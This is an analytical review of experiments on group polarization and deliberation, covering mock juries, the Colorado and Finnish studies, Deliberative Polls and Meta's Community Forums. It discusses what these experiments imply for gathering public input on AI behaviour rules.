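*Deliberating about Dollars* reports a different pattern for verdicts given on a scale of how severely to punish. Discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary group polarization. So the form of the question affected which kind of shift appeared. A developer who asks groups to set a number with no natural ceiling, such as a fine or a waiting period, might see every group's number rise, but see ratings of the same policy move further apart.

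The test that Luskin and colleagues propose, in which an average P near zero suggests good deliberation, could also miss a rhetorical asymmetry. Suppose a strict chatbot rule is easier to argue for than a lenient one. Half the groups start at 0.6 in favour of the strict rule, half start at 0.4, and discussion raises every group by 0.1. The first half polarize (P = +0.1) and the second half moderate (P = −0.1), so P averages zero even though every group has moved toward strictness. An organiser would see this only by also looking at the raw change in the mean.

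Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic. If each jury had just adopted the median of its six members' individual awards, awards for the same case should have varied less between juries than between individuals, since a median smooths out unusual opinions. Instead, the members of one jury came to agree on a figure that another jury hearing the same case might have found absurd. An AI project that runs one focus group per community has the same problem, because it cannot tell how much of the group's conclusion a second group from that community would share.

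The study compares private judgments before discussion with joint verdicts after it. Some jurors may have agreed to award $1 million while still thinking $200,000 was enough, and the verdict would not show this.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups, usually of six people, discussed each issue for about fifteen minutes and tried to reach a joint verdict. Members recorded their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

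Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart than they began. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the experiment, reports that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. The groups therefore both polarized and homogenized, and the shift did not depend on people having to state their view in front of others.

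These two changes are partly one change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group with mean m can have a standard deviation of at most

√(m(1 − m))

which is 0.5 for a group at the midpoint, 0.3 for a group at 0.9 and about 0.22 for a group at 0.95. A group that moves toward the end of the scale therefore has less room to disagree, whether or not anyone feels pressure to conform. Boulder residents who already strongly supported a climate treaty had little room to do anything except crowd together at the top. To show separately that discussion reduced disagreement, researchers would want groups whose spread fell while their mean stayed away from the ends.

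On the climate question, many of the conservatives began close to neutral on a treaty and ended up opposing it. They may not have thought about it before, so the shift does not by itself show that they reached a view they would reject on reflection. It is suspicious, though, because the sessions gave them so little to reflect on. They had no balanced briefing, no experts to question and no trained moderator to bring out the opposing case, and the other people in the room already shared their politics.

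The title refers to Deliberation Day, a national holiday proposed by James Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman, on which citizens would meet to discuss an election. But the Colorado sessions left out most of what Fishkin builds into a Deliberative Poll, so they are better evidence of what happens when an organiser puts like-minded people in a room and lets them talk. That is still useful, because many focus groups and community workshops are run in much the same way.

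The experiment is less informative about why the shift happened. All the groups were like-minded, so there were no mixed groups to show whether like-mindedness caused it. No control group took the survey without a discussion, so some of the movement may be ordinary drift. The 63 participants, in groups of about six, also held only around ten discussions, and their answers were not independent because group members influenced one another.

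The result has nonetheless become a standard reference for people who build tools for group discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) cite it among their reasons for using a language model to voice the views of people missing from the room. They tried their tool in a student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 members had chosen to attend, and most already cared about the subject. Fulay and Roy also note more recent evidence that like-minded groups can become more moderate if the discussion has enough structure.

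### Keeping or sharing money

In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had people divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, so giving had a financial cost, unlike stating an opinion about a climate treaty. Their experiment is one of the few on values that directly compare like-minded with mixed groups.

Participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, each had ten points, worth €0.50 each, and first decided alone how many to keep. The researchers then put 216 of them into groups of three, some like-minded and some mixed. People who had kept more than six points counted as selfish, those who had kept fewer as generous, and those who had kept exactly six as fair. The researchers had planned a cut-off of five but moved it to six, the median, after seeing the first decisions. Each group had up to fifteen minutes to talk in an anonymous chat before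 voting on how much its members would keep. Finally, everyone decided alone again.

| Average points kept | Alone, before | In the group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded selfish groups (48 people) | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Like-minded generous groups (36) | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed groups (132) | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |
| Selfish members of mixed groups (58) | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
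| Generous members of mixed groups (50) | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |
| Fair members of mixed groups (24) | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.25 |

Discussion among like-minded people does not always polarize them. After discussion, the selfish groups kept 7.19 points, down from 9.04. On a scale from 0 to 1 with neutral at an even split, this is a large moderation (P = −0.185). The generous groups also moved toward the middle, but only by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Selfish people gave up slightly more in mixed groups (2.29 points) than in like-minded ones (1.85), so most of the moderation happened even when everyone in the chat had started out selfish.

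The drop during the group decision largely disappeared when members of the selfish groups next decided alone. They kept 8.58 points, which the researchers found was not significantly different from what they had kept at the start. Some of the remaining fall of 0.46 is probably due to selection, because people chosen for keeping a lot the first time tend to keep somewhat less the second time whatever happens in between. Selection can't easily explain the much larger drop during the group decision, since it would not make people keep more again a few minutes later.

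Appeals to fairness were the most common type of argument in the chats, although eight of the 21 groups that made them used them to justify keeping more. Some selfish participants hid what they had done in the first round, and some groups barely discussed the matter because the first person to speak proposed an amount that nobody would object to. The average chat lasted about five minutes. Jachimowicz and Puppe conclude that the groups moderated because people voted for what seemed socially appropriate, not because arguments persuaded them, since persuasion should have carried over into the last round.

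Their regression analysis compares kinds of people within the group round and does not measure how anyone changed. It finds that being selfish in a like-minded group adds 2.2 points, which the researchers interpret as selfish people reinforcing their initial behaviour. Selfish like-minded groups kept 3.77 points more than generous ones. In mixed groups, whose members had to settle on a shared amount, selfish members ended up only about 1.8 points above the others. These two gaps differ by about two points even though selfish people kept less in a group than alone.

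There are also reasons to be cautious about the moderation. People who already keep nine points out of ten can become more selfish by only one point, so the design left little room for polarization. The 48 people in selfish groups formed just 16 groups, and significance tests that treat them as 48 separate cases make the group result look more certain than it is. Participants also didn't know that the researchers had matched them with similar people. A selfish proposal might be less embarrassing in a workshop whose members know they share a view.

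Earlier experiments with versions of this game found effects in different directions. In 1997 Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found that teams gave away more than individuals. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter reported in 2009 that teams were more selfish and that the most selfish member had the most influence. In Ferreira and colleagues' Lyon experiment, discussion made people more egalitarian. None of these results is a safe basis for predicting which way a group will move on a new question about sharing. But the Karlsruhe and Lyon experiments also recorded what people chose after leaving the group, and in both, much of the group's influence faded.

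### Sacrificing one person to save several

Group discussion can also change answers to moral dilemmas that involve no money. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami asked groups of four or five people whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, as in the classic example of killing one person to save several. Participants judged the dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again.

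The groups approved of such acts more than their members did individually, before or after the discussion. A second experiment, held online, found the same increase, along with lower anxiety during and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that being in a group relieves some of the stress of endorsing a violation, so people can accept acts they would find too uncomfortable to endorse alone.

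As with the dollar awards, this shift goes in one particular direction, and it would count as polarization only in groups that already leaned toward approval. It is also ambiguous, because a group that approves of sacrificing one person may care more about saving lives than its members did alone, care less about the rule against killing, or be readier to act. These possibilities would call for different instructions to an AI system. The first might justify a rule about weighing benefits to everyone affected, while acting on the second would weaken protections that the members, asked individually, still wanted.

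### Joint decisions and private answers

An AI project can record what a group agrees on or ask each member separately afterwards. In several of these experiments, the two methods would have given different results.

| Experiment | Group decision, compared with earlier private answers | Members' own answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Early risky-choice studies | More risk | More risk, even weeks later |
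| French students | More extreme | More extreme |
| Racial attitudes | – | High- and low-prejudice groups further apart |
| Mock juries | Higher dollar awards, more extreme ratings | – |
| Colorado | More extreme | More extreme and more alike |
| Keeping or sharing money | Selfish groups kept much less | Close to where they began |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | More approval of sacrifice | Less approval than in the group |

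The opinion studies tend to show shifts that people keep when they answer alone. In the money and sacrifice experiments, the group decision was further from the private answers members gave before and after it. One possible reason is that agreeing to a joint act differs from revising an opinion, because the group shares the blame or expects a show of decency. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the period, the country and whether the task involved money, so we can't be sure.

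Requiring a group to give a single answer adds its own pressure. Jachimowicz and Puppe required some groups to agree unanimously or receive no allocation, and let others vote freely, with the median vote deciding. Like-minded selfish groups kept 6.8 points under unanimity and 7.6 under the median rule, so the need to agree did matter there. But 29 of the 37 groups that were free to disagree still voted unanimously, so telling a workshop that it needn't reach consensus will not necessarily stop its members from seeking one.

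Asking for opinions privately removes the pressure to agree in public, but the timing also matters. People in Colorado gave their final opinions just after trying to reach a verdict with their neighbours, when the group's arguments were fresh and they had yet to hear opposing ones. The risky-choice studies suggest that some shifts last for weeks, but they can't show that a changed view about a chatbot's political neutrality would last after a conversation with a friend who disagrees.

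Experiments with online discussion have also produced mixed results. Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues found in 2002 that groups polarized more when members could not see or identify one another, apparently because they produced more new arguments and tried harder to outdo one another. The same year, Jacqueline Taylor and John MacDonald studied online discussions spread over two weeks and found less polarization than laboratory work had led them to expect. Longer, more natural discussions may give people time to cool off or to talk to someone outside the group.

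To measure the effect of discussion itself, researchers need to assign people at random to either a discussion or a survey-only control. Randomly assigning people to like-minded or mixed groups measures the effect of group composition instead. The Colorado study did neither, and Jachimowicz and Puppe varied group composition but had everyone discuss. Even with perfect randomisation, these experiments would estimate only the effect of a short conversation without a briefing. Finnish researchers have since varied the briefing, the rules of discussion and the composition of the groups.

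## Experiments that vary group composition and discussion rules

The like-minded groups in Colorado had no briefing, rules or moderator, so their shift could have come from talking with like-minded people or from talking without guidance. Two Finnish experiments tested these explanations separately. In 2012 researchers gave every group the same briefing, rules and moderation, and varied who was in each group. In 2014 they put everyone in like-minded groups and varied the rules.

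### Immigration in like-minded and mixed groups

For the first experiment, reported in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä sent a survey to 12,000 randomly chosen adults around the city of Turku. Of these, 4,681 answered its 14 questions, such as whether Finland should take more immigrants. The researchers added up each person's answers to get a score from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They classed people below 6.7 as restrictive and people above 8.3 as permissive, and did not invite anyone in between to take part.

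Within each camp, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a like-minded group, a mixed group or a survey-only control. On the day, 86 restrictive and 121 permissive people turned up. They formed five restrictive groups, ten permissive groups and eleven mixed groups of four restrictive and four permissive people. The control consisted of 369 other volunteers.

Participants first saw a slide show of basic facts about immigration and then talked for a little over three hours. The rules asked them to respect other people's opinions, give reasons for their own and stay open to other points of view. A trained moderator listed the themes that members wanted to discuss, and stepped in mainly when someone dominated, withdrew or was rude. The briefing gave participants no opposing arguments, and *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2017) explains that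 the researchers left out controversial material, including statistics on crime and unemployment.

The table shows average scores. The last column subtracts the change in the matching control group.

| | Before | After | Three weeks later | Change | Change beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups (42 people) | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive, mixed groups (44) | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
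| Restrictive, control (194) | 4.21 | 4.70 | – | +0.50 | – |
| Permissive, like-minded groups (77) | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Permissive, mixed groups (44) | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
| Permissive, control (175) | 10.06 | 9.55 | – | −0.51 | – |

In the experiment's best-known result, people with restrictive views on immigration became more tolerant of it even when they talked only with one another. This is the opposite of group polarization. Four of the five restrictive groups became more tolerant, and 10 of their 42 members crossed the midpoint of the scale. In mixed groups, restrictive participants moved much further in the same direction, while permissive participants hardly moved. Permissive participants in like-minded groups polarized slightly.

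### Regression to the mean

The best-known result looks much weaker when compared with the control group. Restrictive people who only filled in surveys also became more tolerant, by 0.50, so discussion could explain only 0.17 of the 0.67 change among those who took part in it. Grönlund and colleagues report that the 0.67 change was significant at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level. For 42 people, that implies a standard error of roughly 0.19 to 0.25, so a difference of 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

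The control groups probably moved because of regression to the mean, in which people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. This probably happened in the Karlsruhe money experiment too. The two control groups moved toward the middle by almost the same amount, as expected if this is the reason. The researchers also suggest that the survey prompted people to think about immigration. Both effects would also have occurred in the people who went on to a discussion.

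Simple subtraction slightly overcorrects for regression in the restrictive like-minded groups. By chance, they started closer to the middle than the controls did, so they had less room to regress. If regression is proportional to the distance from 7.5, the centre of the band the researchers left out, the expected drift for these groups is about 0.37 and discussion accounts for about 0.30. An effect of 0.30 is still within the range of chance.

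Restrictive participants who began below 5 moved furthest, by more than 1.2 points in the like-minded groups. Regression to the mean also moves the most extreme scorers furthest, so this shift does not by itself show that discussion persuaded even committed opponents of immigration.

The control group strengthens the evidence that permissive people polarized. Permissive controls drifted down by 0.51 while permissive like-minded groups rose by 0.29, and the gap of 0.80 is more than three times its standard error if participants are treated as independent. So the experiment gives good evidence that restrictive people did not polarize, weak evidence that talking to one another made them more tolerant, and fairly good evidence that permissive people did polarize. Summarizing the result as deliberation preventing polarization leaves out the finding about permissive people.

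Mixing still made a large difference. Because people were assigned to groups at random, we can directly compare restrictive people in mixed and like-minded groups. Those in mixed groups moved 1.13 points further, and their lower starting point would account for only about 0.1 points of that.

### Socially approved answers

All four sets of participants ended up more permissive than we would expect from the control groups. This resembles the jury experiments, where arguments for higher awards had an advantage whatever the jurors first thought. Here, permissive arguments may have had an advantage because they were better, or because people were reluctant to sound hostile to immigrants in front of strangers.

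Attendance suggests that some people did feel uncomfortable. Of the 183 restrictive people invited, 97 did not attend, and they were more opposed to immigration than those who did. But a general wish to give approved answers in surveys can't explain the results, because the controls answered the same questions and the permissive controls became less permissive. Any pressure to give approved answers would have to come from attending the event. Restrictive people from like-minded groups became even more tolerant in the three weeks afterward, which is hard to explain if they were only pretending on the day. But the researchers did not survey the controls again at that point, so some of this later change could also be drift unrelated to the event.

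At the end of the discussion day, participants could give €5 of their €90 reward to the Red Cross, a response that is harder to fake because it costs money. Half of the permissive participants and 28% of the restrictive ones donated. They had not been offered this choice beforehand, so the donations can't show whether the discussion made them more or less willing to give.

Even with better data, it would be hard to tell approved answers from good reasoning. The rules asked people to justify their opinions, and someone who objects to immigrants out of plain dislike may have nothing to say that sounds like a justification. Grönlund and colleagues think deliberation should filter out prejudice in this way. Organisers may agree, but such rules still favour some values over others, and an alignment target built from the final survey will reflect that.

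### Facts and empathy

Sunstein had warned that like-minded groups also amplify factual mistakes. The researchers tested this with ten questions about immigration and found that correct answers rose from 43% to 63%, with similar gains in every type of group. The gains came from the six questions that the organisers' slide show had covered. On the other four, like-minded groups went from 33% to 32% correct and mixed groups from 29% to 31%, so people apparently learned almost no facts from each other.

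How much people learned did not predict how far their opinions moved. The makeup of their discussion group was a better predictor. People with restrictive views on immigration moved further toward tolerance in mixed groups, and also in groups that included an immigrant. Learning and opinion change therefore seem to have had different causes, so even when briefing materials are balanced, a change of opinion may not be due to them.

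Grönlund and colleagues also asked how willing people were to consider immigrants' perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The control groups did not change on this measure. Like-minded discussion again moved permissive people further in the direction they already leaned, from 0.67 to 0.71, while those in mixed groups slipped from 0.63 to 0.60. The difference between those changes was statistically significant. Restrictive people rose by 0.04 in like-minded groups and 0.07 in mixed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

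### The Swedish language, with and without rules

The 2014 experiment could show what difference rules and a moderator made, which the 2012 experiment could not because every group had them. Its topic was the status of Swedish, Finland's second national language, which Finnish-speaking pupils have to study at school. The researchers surveyed Finnish speakers across the country, again scored them from 0 to 14, and invited opponents of Swedish, who scored 6 or below, and supporters, who scored above 8 (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018, *Samtal om svenskan*).

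The analysis covers 187 people. All of them discussed the issue for two hours with others on their own side, either in person or by video, after receiving the same neutral information pack. Random assignment decided whether their group had rules. In groups with rules, a moderator enforced five of them:

- Everyone should be able to take part equally.
- There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth on the matter.
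- People should always try to give reasons for their opinions.
- They should treat one another with respect and keep an open mind about other views, including those held elsewhere in society.
- They should try to see things from other people's positions.

In the other groups, the moderator sat and watched. Participants learned what the experiment was comparing only after it was over.

| | Before | Change | Direction |
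|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, with rules (46 people) | 4.15 | +0.32 | Moderation |
| Opponents, without rules (42) | 4.15 | −0.25 | Polarization |
| Supporters, with rules (52) | 10.24 | −0.03 | Almost none |
| Supporters, without rules (47) | 10.18 | +0.37 | Polarization |

With the two camps combined, groups without rules polarized by an average of 0.31 points, while groups with rules moderated by 0.16. In an English-language article on the same experiment, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019), the researchers conclude that deliberative norms made it possible to avoid polarization.

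The design isolates the effect of the rules because the groups with rules and the groups without them were otherwise the same on average. Both sets of groups were like-minded, discussed the same issue and read the same information. The researchers also selected both sets by the same cut-offs, so regression to the mean should have moved them equally and should cancel out when we compare them.

Each group's measured change includes any drift that would have happened without discussion, and the experiment had no survey-only control to measure that drift. Suppose opponents and supporters would each have drifted 0.4 points toward the middle without discussion, slightly less than the controls did in the immigration experiment. Discussion with rules would then have polarized opponents by 0.08 points and supporters by 0.37, compared with 0.65 and 0.77 without rules. The estimated benefit of the rules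 would be the same, but they would have reduced polarization without preventing it.

The effect is also small and somewhat uncertain. The combined difference of 0.47 points is about 3% of the scale. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and a 10% significance threshold. By that standard, the rules made a significant difference in both camps (p = 0.04 for opponents and 0.05 for supporters). Two-tailed tests would roughly double those p-values, so neither camp's result would meet the usual 5% threshold, although the combined result probably still would.

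The clearest effects were on opinions about whether school Swedish should be voluntary, which was in the news at the time. Opponents also became more doubtful that having two languages benefits the economy when they talked without rules, and less doubtful when they had rules. Agreement with broader statements of principle, such as that it would be sad if Swedish disappeared from Finland, hardly changed. If the same holds for AI, unstructured discussion might change people's views on a specific chatbot rule more than their views on the principle behind it, but this is a guess based on only 14 statements about one issue.

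### Which part of the rules works

Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the moderator together, so an organiser can't tell which parts to copy. In theory, a moderator helps a like-minded group by getting members to examine their own arguments and reminding them that people outside the room have reasons for disagreeing. That would partly make up for the absence of opponents. But telling people, as a rule, that nobody has the final truth might also lead them to choose milder answers only because the organisers seem to want them.

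*The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, covers three US experiments from 2009 or earlier. The researchers found little evidence that a group's ideological or demographic make-up influenced its members' opinions afterwards. Telling moderators to be active or passive made no difference, and neither did making people's survey answers public. J-PAL concludes that organisers can create settings where group composition has no effect, but the experiments could not show which features of the setting were responsible.

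### People who polarize and people who moderate

Some people in a discussion become more extreme while others in the same discussion become less so, which averages don't show. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, returned to the immigration experiment to compare these two kinds of people. They did not differ in social background, how they thought or how they felt. Both learned during the day and showed fairly high empathy, and group pressure barely mattered for either. The researchers therefore object to treating polarization as suspicious and moderation as healthy.

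The researchers are right that the direction of a change is a poor guide to its quality, as Luskin and colleagues' theory also implies. But the similarity between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted people by which way their answers moved, and answers move partly by chance, as the controls show. If chance put many people in the wrong group, the groups would look alike even if real polarizers and moderators were quite different.

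However, participants were more likely to polarize against immigration in groups with few immigrants. The researchers did not assign immigrants to groups to test this effect, so something else about those groups may be responsible. Still, the result suggests that organisers should consider which people are missing from a discussion, as well as which opinions. People who all support a strict rule for a medical chatbot might discuss the rule quite differently if one of them relied on such a chatbot.

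### Equality and ease

Like-minded groups may have benefits that opinion scores don't capture. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, 2017) used the immigration experiment to study participants with fewer of the resources that make political argument easier. These participants felt that discussion was more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, but more advantaged participants talked more in both. This matters for the argument that disadvantaged people need protected groups of their own, because an organiser who relies on participants' impressions may overlook whose views take up most of the transcript.

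A Swiss arts-funding committee let the same people try both arrangements. In 2024 the Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, whose members are residents invited at random, had 381,500 Swiss francs to distribute. Members first voted online for the projects they liked (Yang and Bachmann, 2025, *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*). An algorithm for sharing the budget fairly between voters allocated half the money, and 35 members met to allocate the rest.

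To form groups, the researchers reduced each person's votes to a point on a two-dimensional map and cut the map into six wedges. People in the same wedge met in the first round, then moved to groups that mixed people from different wedges in the second. In both rounds, each group chose and ranked five projects.

| Members who agreed that | Like-minded round | Mixed round |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a decision was easy | 83% | 65% |
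| The decisions reflected their preferences | 76% | 55% |

The like-minded round also changed which projects won funding. Of the 17 projects funded through discussion, seven won mainly because of that round and three mainly because of the mixed round. The other seven would have won on the online vote alone. This was roughly what the organisers wanted, since they had started with like-minded groups to give minority tastes a chance before the majority gave its views.

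Age may have mattered too. In the mixed round, groups' choices matched the earlier votes of the youngest third of members less closely. The match seemed to improve for the oldest third, though that change was not statistically significant. Younger people may have deferred to older ones or been more open to new ideas.

These results don't show whether like-minded discussion distorts preferences or protects them. The experiment compared individuals' votes with their groups' later choices, so we don't know whether anyone privately changed their mind. The like-minded round always came first, and people may have found the second round harder because they were tired or had to reopen decisions they had just made. The slices were also only roughly like-minded, because they were based on each person's direction from the centre of the map and ignored distance. Someone with average tastes could land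 in a slice because of one or two votes.

### Gaps in the evidence

No experiment here tested every combination of group composition and discussion rules. To do that, a researcher would need like-minded and mixed groups, some of each kind with rules and some without, all discussing the same question, plus a control group that only takes the survey. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether rules matter more in like-minded groups or whether mixed groups need them at all.

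Group members' influence on one another also shrinks the samples, as it did in Colorado and Karlsruhe. With m people per group and a correlation ρ between their changes, the effective sample is the actual number divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

There were only five like-minded groups of restrictive people, with 42 people in total. If ρ, the correlation between responses within a group, were 0.1, those 42 people would provide about as much statistical information as 24 independent people, and one persuasive speaker could have noticeably changed the result.

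Both Finnish experiments concerned national policies that people had argued about for years. The work closest to AI is a workshop on AI regulation in Taipei in December 2024, which Yang and Bachmann also describe. The 44 participants had chosen to attend, and moderators invited people with different opinions to speak. Participants voted on five divisive statements before and after discussing them. The average vote on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers warn that showing the votes live may have drawn people toward the prevailing opinion.

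That workshop was about what governments should do. None of these researchers asked people how an AI system itself should behave, or what it should put first when two good aims conflict. The opinion scores in the Finnish experiments would not show a change in those priorities. For example, a person can support both honesty and kindness at 0.9 before and after a discussion and still change their mind about which a chatbot should choose when the two conflict.

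## Before-and-after evidence from Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls have involved far more people than the Finnish experiments. But organisers assign people to groups at random, so few groups consist entirely of people who start on the same side. The polls are therefore good evidence about well-organised mixed groups but only indirect evidence about like-minded ones.

### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues combined 21 polls held between 1994 and 2009, on subjects ranging from the British monarchy to electricity supply in Texas. Eleven were held in the United States and five in Britain. Sixteen of the 21 were face to face. The polls had 5,736 people discuss 139 policy issues in 372 small groups. Each group discussed only its own poll's issues, so there are 2,601 combinations of group and issue.

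| On a scale from 0 to 1 | Average | Share of combinations above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization (H) | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group polarization (P) | −0.022 | 45.4% |

Groups became slightly more alike and moved slightly toward neutral. The share that polarized was not statistically distinguishable from half. Average movement toward the initial views of male, better-educated or richer members was no more than 0.015 in either direction. Individual answers moved by 0.203 on average, about a fifth of the scale, so these small averages were not due to people refusing to change their minds.

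The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the groups' movement cancelled out. Let *a* be the average movement of the combinations that polarized and *b* the average movement of those that moderated. Group means moved by 0.092 on average regardless of direction, so

0.454a + 0.546b = 0.092

0.454a − 0.546b = −0.022

which gives a ≈ 0.08 and b ≈ 0.10. A developer who ran just one of these groups on one question would have had nearly an even chance of getting an answer about 0.08 closer to the extreme than the group's starting point. The other groups that make the average look harmless would not have been there.

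Chance could produce these opposite movements even if no forceful speakers were pulling groups in different directions. If people changed their answers independently, with as many going up as down, individual changes averaging 0.203 would still shift the mean of a 15-person group by about 0.05 (0.203/√15 ≈ 0.052). Chance could therefore account for over half of the typical group's movement, with the briefing, the arguments and social pressure accounting for the rest in unknown proportions.

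Random error also biases P toward moderation. If a group's true average is 0.50 but careless answers put it at 0.54 in the first survey, the second survey will probably come out nearer to 0.50, for a P of about −0.04. If the error had put the group at 0.46 instead, its average would probably rise toward 0.50, and P would again be about −0.04. Either way, the group would count as moderating even though its members had not changed their minds. For groups that start well away from neutral, errors in the two directions cancel out. The analysis compares participants only with their own earlier answers, so random error could account for some or all of the 0.022 average moderation, and could even be hiding a little polarization.

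Groups whose members became more alike also tended to polarize, with a correlation between H and P of 0.358, which Luskin and colleagues call modest. Each change accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other in these polls (0.358² ≈ 0.128), whereas Sunstein treats the two as closely related.

### Answering the same questions twice

The Community Forums that Meta held with Stanford in 2022 and 2023 had large control groups that only took the surveys, so Goyal and colleagues could measure how much answers change without discussion. The 2022 forum, on safety in virtual-reality spaces, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls in four countries. Both forums assigned people to the discussions at random, and everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

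| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation (τ) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

People's rank order changed more when they discussed the questions than when they only answered them twice. The rank correlation (τ) between first and second answers was lower among participants than among controls, who had no discussion, on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. Because the researchers break ties, the share of pairs of people who swap places is (1 − τ)/2. In 2022, about 38 pairs in 100 swapped places among participants, compared with 35 among controls. In 2023 the figures were 34 and 31. So discussion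 had a consistent effect, but most of the reordering would have happened without it.

The median variance fell among participants in both years, but in 2022 it fell further among the controls. Relative to answering twice without it, discussion typically kept opinions further apart in 2022 and brought them closer together in 2023. The change in variance also differed much more from question to question among participants than among controls.

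Regression to the mean does not explain why the controls converged. It changes which people give extreme answers, but if both surveys are equally noisy, it does not make extreme answers rarer. Survey researchers use the term *panel conditioning* for changes that come from having answered the questions before.

Panel conditioning may account for much of the homogenization in the 21 older polls. A 6.8% fall in variance is a fall of about 3.5% in the standard deviation. For a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues describe as middling, that is a fall of about 0.0085, or roughly two thirds of the average homogenization they found. This assumes that people in those polls reacted to a second survey as Meta's controls did, which nobody can check from the combined results.

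The last row of the table shows mean reversion, the tendency of people with high initial ratings to come down and people with low ones to go up. It is the correlation between a person's first answer and their change, with the sign reversed. If people answered completely at random both times, it would be about 0.71 (1/√2), so the controls' 0.582 and 0.526 reflect a great deal of noise. Across questions, mean reversion was higher among participants than controls by a median of 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that discussion modestly softens extreme views.

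That interpretation is less secure than it looks, because this measure overlaps heavily with rank correlation. If the spread of answers is the same in both surveys and r is the ordinary correlation between them, then

mean reversion = √((1 − r)/2)

Anything that makes people's second answers harder to predict from their first therefore increases mean reversion, including persuasion that pushes people in random directions. As already shown, discussion made second answers less predictable in both forums. The excess of 0.019 and 0.048 mostly reflects that result, so it is weak evidence that extreme views in particular softened.

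The analysis is limited as evidence about group polarization in two ways. It measures spread across the whole sample, so each discussion group could have converged on a different opinion without the overall variance falling. It also leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022 the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls, so discussion helped some people form a view. People who start without an opinion may be the easiest for a group to sway, and many people are likely to have no opinion about how an unfamiliar AI system should behave.

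### Parties that moved closer together

The best-known poll on partisan division is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, while a control group of 844 only took the surveys. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the strongest possible answer, at opposite ends of the scale, and most party members with an opinion were on the same side as those in their party who had chosen the strongest answer.

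Stanford News (2021) reported, from an early version of the analysis, that the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, 19 of them significantly. The control group changed very little. The table shows average support for four of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
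| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Require zero-emission vehicles | 3.25 → 3.15 | 6.9 → 6.09 | 3.66 → 2.94 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between parties can shrink even when one party becomes more extreme. On refugees, Democrats moved further toward the extreme they already leaned to, and the gap shrank only because Republicans moved even more in the same direction, crossing the midpoint. Under the study's definition, a proposal can count as depolarized even if the gap grows, as long as both parties end up on the same side. This is a sensible way to study whether opponents can find agreement, but the headline figure does not show the Democrats' movement, which matters for group polarization.

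On four of the five immigration proposals in this set, both parties became more welcoming, whichever side they started on. The shift resembles the one in the Finnish immigration experiment, and again the cause could be either better arguments or a reluctance to sound hostile. The questionnaires were confidential, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can keep a view they first adopted to get along with others.

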